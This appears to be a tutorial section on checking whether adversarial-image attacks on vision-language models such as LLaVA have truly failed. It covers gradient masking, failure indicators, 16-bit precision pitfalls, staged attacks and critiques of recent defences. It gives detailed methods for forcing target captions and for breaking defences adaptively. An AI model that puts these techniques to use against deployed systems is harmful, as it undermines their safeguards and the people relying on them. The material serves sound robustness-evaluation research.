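Qwen2.5-VL could have seemed robust from the shopping results alone. Any robustness test can mislead this way. An attack that succeeds on 71% of images proves that at least 71% are vulnerable. The other 29% may be safe, or the search may have missed a solution, and the success rate is the same either way. A weak optimiser therefore errs only by making a model, or a defence added to it, look safer than it is.

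### Gradient masking

A defence causes *gradient masking* if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients, although adversarial images still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their developers had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, while staying within the limits each defence's paper had set for attackers.

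One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so backpropagation gives no usable gradient. A classifier with this encoding still labelled 50% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under an attack that the encoding's developers designed for it, at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by keeping the real encoding in the forward pass but computing gradients from a similar function without jumps, much like the straight-through gradient for image tokenisers.

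The developers' own results for a version with adversarial training contained a warning. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but images made on a different network reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used those same images, so the white-box search must have missed them. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
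- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient search finds none.
- An attack with no budget limit still fails on some images.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

An undefended VLM has no component designed to hide gradients, but faulty attack code can still hide them, for example when a raw probability rounds to zero. The attack then fails because of the bug, which makes the model look robust.

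### Six indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) describes six measurements that a tester can automate to detect signs of a failed attack. They were developed mainly for classifiers, and several need adjusting for a sequence loss.

The **unavailable gradients** indicator flags an image if its gradient has zero length or if computing it causes an error. It flagged defensive distillation, a training method that makes a classifier so confident that its gradients become numerically unusable. Accuracy under attack dropped from 95% to 1% once Pintor and colleagues computed the loss from the logits. For a sentence, the tester should also compute the gradient of each token's loss separately, because the summed gradient can hide a zero for one token. Counting the pixels whose gradient is exactly zero also helps, since clipping inside the loss can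 zero the gradient for some pixels but not others.

**Unstable predictions.** The tester measures the loss $L_0$ at the image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at $s$ random points close to it, then computes

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

Pintor and colleagues use 100 points and flag an image if $V$ is at least 10%. A high $V$ means the model behaves randomly or its loss is too jagged for one gradient to be informative. The remedy is to average gradients over many random draws.

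Their points lie within a straight-line distance of 0.001. Spread over the 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 input, that changes each value by about 0.0004 brightness levels, which 16-bit arithmetic would mostly round away. They chose the distance to match the step size of their attacks, so for a PGD step of half a brightness level per pixel, the matching distance is about 1.1. Computing the loss twice on the same image is a simpler test for randomness.

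In a **silent success**, the attack finds an image that fools the model but returns a later one that doesn't. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries. On a defence that randomly transforms its input, the fault affected 33% of the images.

When the target is a sentence, the attack should save any image for which the model ranks every target token first, not just the image with the lowest average loss. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* keeps only the final image of its 500-step visual-token attack, so its success rates may be slightly too low.

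**Incomplete optimisation.** Let $\hat L_j$ be the lowest loss found up to step $j$ of an $n$-step run. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last $k$ steps:

$$D = \frac{\hat L_{n-k} - \hat L_n}{\hat L_0 - \hat L_n}.$$

Pintor and colleagues set $k = 10$ and flag a run if $D$ is at least 1%. One defence seemed to keep 48% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD, but 100 steps reduced this to zero.

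Ten steps are too few to judge a long run. If the loss falls at a constant rate for 10,000 steps, the last ten contribute 0.1% of the improvement, so the indicator doesn't detect that the loss is still falling. Measuring the improvement over the last tenth of the run avoids this.

The number of steps matters on LLaVA too. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used Auto-PGD to try to make the model output six target strings, on 25 images each, and counted a success only if the output contained the exact string. At a budget of 2/255, 59.3% of attempts succeeded after 500 iterations, ranging from 7 of 25 images for the hardest string to all 25 for the easiest. Every attempt succeeded after 10,000 iterations, so a tester who stopped at 500 would have wrongly concluded that undefended LLaVA resists about two in five attempts. At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough every time.

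An adversarial image can succeed on the model it was optimised against but fail to transfer to the model under test. For example, a defended network that used JPEG compression kept 74% accuracy in its developers' test, where the images were optimised against the network without the compression. An attack that included the compression reduced this to about 1%.

VLM attackers also optimise against a stand-in, with unrounded pixels and often rewritten preprocessing. To locate a failure, the tester can check in order:

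1. whether every target token ranks first for the unrounded image under teacher forcing;
2. whether the model writes the sentence freely from that image;
3. whether it still does so after rounding;
4. whether it does so from the saved file with the original preprocessing.

A failure at the second step suggests a bug, such as a different prompt format, because greedy decoding should reproduce a target whose tokens all rank first.

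To check for **unconstrained attack failure**, the tester removes the limit on how much the attack can change the image, so pixels can take any value from black to white. For a classifier, a solution then exists, because some image belongs to the target class. If the attack still fails, its search is stuck. This indicator flagged six published robust classifiers, each on at least two of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call the evaluations of these classifiers unreliable, though the flags don't show how far the true accuracy lies below the reported one.

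For an arbitrary target sentence, there may be no image that makes the model write it. The tester can guarantee that one exists by choosing as the target a caption that the model writes for another photograph of the same size, with the same prompt and greedy decoding. That photograph is a solution. If PGD can't find any image that produces the caption, even with no limit on how much it changes the starting image, the search is at fault.

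### More checks for a sentence

When an attack fails, a tester can shorten the target to check whether the attack is faulty or the sentence was too long to force. If the attack can force one token but not twenty, the gradients and the code probably work. This test only works with a token that the model wouldn't write anyway, so "A" is a poor choice for an image whose caption already begins with "A". The tester can then add tokens one at a time until the attack fails.

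The share of pixels at their limits shows whether the budget is holding the search back, but very large steps put pixels there even if the search is making no progress. A better measure combines position and gradient:

$$G = \sum_i |g_i|\, d_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $d_i$ is its distance to the limit in the direction that lowers the loss. $G$ is the further fall in the loss that the straight-line approximation predicts if every pixel moves all the way to that limit. Optimisation theory calls it the Frank–Wolfe gap. In the two-pixel example from the introduction to PGD, the search reached 104 and 200. The first pixel is at its limit and contributes nothing. The second has a gradient of 0.5 and could fall by four levels, so $G = 2$. At the best allowed point, $G = 0$.

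If the loss has stalled but $G$ is large, a small enough step would still lower the loss, so the step size is too large. If $G$ is near zero but the gradients are large, the pixels that most affect the loss are at their limits, and the tester should try a larger perturbation budget. If both are near zero, the search is on a plateau or at a local optimum. A small change to the pixels should raise the loss at a local optimum but hardly change it on a plateau.

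Raising the budget also tests whether the search works. If success rises steeply with the budget, the gradients are useful and the smaller budget probably limited the attack. If success doesn't rise, the attack should be checked for faults. For instance, PGD's flat success rate on Qwen3-VL may have come from early stopping.

A step-size sweep should continue until attack success falls at both ends of the range. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, the largest step size gave the best result, so an even larger one might have done slightly better.

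| Check | Result that casts doubt on the attack | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, overall and for each token | Zero, or exactly zero for many pixels | Rounding, clipping inside the loss or a step that blocks gradients |
| Loss computed twice on the same image | The values differ | Randomness in the model or defence |
| Loss and rank of each token | One token stays improbable while the average falls | The loss rewards progress on the other tokens |
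| One-token target | The attack fails here too | A fault in the code, step size or precision |
| Share of pixels at their limits, and $G$ | $G$ is large but the loss has stalled | Steps too large |
| Loss over the last tenth of the run | Still falling | Too few steps, or steps too small |
| Step-size sweep | Success varies sharply, or is highest at the end of the range | Badly chosen step size |
| Restarts | Some succeed and others fail | Local optima |
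| Larger budget | Success doesn't rise | Stuck search, early stopping or unsuitable loss |
| No budget, with a caption from another photograph | The attack fails | Plateau, local optimum or broken gradients |
| All images from the run | An earlier image worked | The attack returned the wrong image |
| Free generation from the saved 8-bit image | The target disappears | Rounding or different preprocessing |

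### Losing the attack to 16-bit arithmetic

Testers often run VLMs in 16-bit formats to save memory, which can weaken an attack without any error message. Half precision stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 at intervals of about 0.0005. If the attack code also stores the image in this format, a pixel in the brighter half of the range doesn't change when a step adds less than about 0.06 brightness levels. In bfloat16, the other common 16-bit format, the intervals in that range are about one brightness level, so any step below half a level has no effect. Auto-PGD at a budget of 4/255 starts with steps of eight levels, so after five halvings it could no longer change the bright pixels in bfloat16. Dark pixels would still change, because both formats store small numbers more finely.

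The fix is to store the image in single precision and convert a copy for the model at each step. Small changes then add up until they are large enough to change the converted copy.

Gradients can also be too small for half precision, which rounds numbers below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero. Averaging the loss over 20 tokens makes every gradient entry 20 times smaller than summing it would. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 before backpropagation can keep entries from rounding to zero, and it doesn't otherwise change PGD's steps because the signs stay the same.

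### A test in stages

Schlarmann and colleagues tested their encoder FARE in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo by measuring how much untargeted attacks could degrade captions and answers. Single precision takes more time and memory, so they used it only for images that had withstood less demanding attacks.

Each photograph came with five captions written by people. For each caption in turn, the evaluation ran 100 iterations of Auto-PGD in half precision to push the model away from it. After every run, it computed the CIDEr score, which measures how well the model's new caption matches the human ones. COCO photographs whose score had fallen below 10 were not attacked again. The rest went on to the next caption and finally to a single-precision attack, which started from the most damaging perturbation so far. For questions about images, the evaluation used the five most common human answers and added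 targeted attacks towards "Maybe" and "Word".

Using OpenFlamingo and 200 COCO photographs, they compared this with the earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which ran entirely in single precision. The table gives CIDEr scores at a budget of 4/255, where a lower score means a stronger attack. The running times are averages over all the settings they compared.

| | Earlier attack | Staged attack |
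|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 5 h 8 min | 40 min |
| Score with the original encoder | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Score with FARE | 55.6 | 21.7 |

Both attacks ruined the undefended model's captions, but FARE looked more than twice as good under the earlier attack as under the staged one. So although breaking an undefended model is a necessary check on an attack, it doesn't show that the attack is strong enough to test a defence.

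Schlarmann and colleagues state that higher precision makes the attack stronger, but the comparison with the earlier attack doesn't isolate the effect of precision. The earlier attack used single precision throughout and was still weaker, so most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as attacking several captions.

In the targeted test with 10,000 iterations, FARE's most robust version withstood all 150 attempts at 4/255, while the original encoder withstood none. That is fairly good evidence of robustness at this budget, because Malik and colleagues later found that targeted attacks on FARE mostly succeed at 8/255. The gradients evidently work, and the smaller budget seems to stop the attack. However, Schlarmann and colleagues varied the number of iterations only for the undefended model, and attacks on a defended one might need more than 10,000.

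### Recent defences for VLMs

Recent defence papers still rely on PGD and Auto-PGD. In 2026, Malik and colleagues tested their retrained versions of LLaVA with 100 iterations of Auto-PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, and with a stronger combination of attacks at 8/255.

They also tested a defence that randomly transforms the image before an undefended model receives it. This raised performance under attack from near zero to the level of the robust models. However, they state that their attacker knew the model's weights but not that the defence existed. So the result doesn't show how the defence would perform against an attacker who averages gradients over the random transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did to break random cropping and rescaling on a classifier.

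*PDA* rewords the question, splits it into simpler ones and combines the answers, without changing the image. An image optimised for one question often fails on others, so this can defeat an attacker who prepared only for the original wording. An attacker who knows about the defence could optimise for many wordings at once, as Bailey and colleagues did for their image attacks. *PDA* does test more than plain PGD, including larger budgets and an adaptive attack on the defence's random components.

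A supplement to *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports results "under stronger attacks", meaning attacks with a budget of 8/255. A larger budget allows bigger changes to the image but doesn't correct a poor step size or a run that is too short. The new encoder beats FARE by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points on captions. On OpenFlamingo, changing the attack moved FARE's score by 34 points, so such a small lead could depend on how well the attack suits each encoder.

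### What a report of a failed attack should state

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, such as a stated accuracy at a stated budget against an attacker with full access. A report of a failed attack on a VLM should give the model version, numerical format, prompt, target sentences, decoding method and success criterion. It should also give the budget, loss, starting point, number of steps, number of restarts and step size, and explain how the tester chose the step size. It should include the results of the checks above and show that the same code succeeds on an easier problem. Wang and colleagues' account of PGD's failure on LLaVA lacks most of these details.

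An evaluation that uses several attacks should count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each break 50 of 100 images, with 10 in common, together they break 90, although either success rate alone suggests that half the images are safe. Each attack also needs enough computing time. Athalye and colleagues consider a limit below several thousand iterations meaningless, because a defence that only slows the search doesn't make the model more robust.

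Even if an attack passes every check and still fails, that doesn't prove the model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. If 150 independent attempts all fail, the attack's success rate is below about 2% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to the same attack on similar images and targets, and a better search could still succeed on all of them.

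Ruling out every attack within a budget requires a mathematical proof. Randomised smoothing, one way to get such a proof, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain straight-line distance can alter the result. Changing every value of a 336 × 336 colour image by 4/255 moves it a distance of about 9.1, so the guarantee must reach that far to cover the whole budget. The guarantee also applies to a single choice between labels, whereas a VLM's caption is a long series of choices. Randomised smoothing inspired *PDA*, which combines answers to reworded questions, but this gives no comparable guarantee against changes to the pixels.
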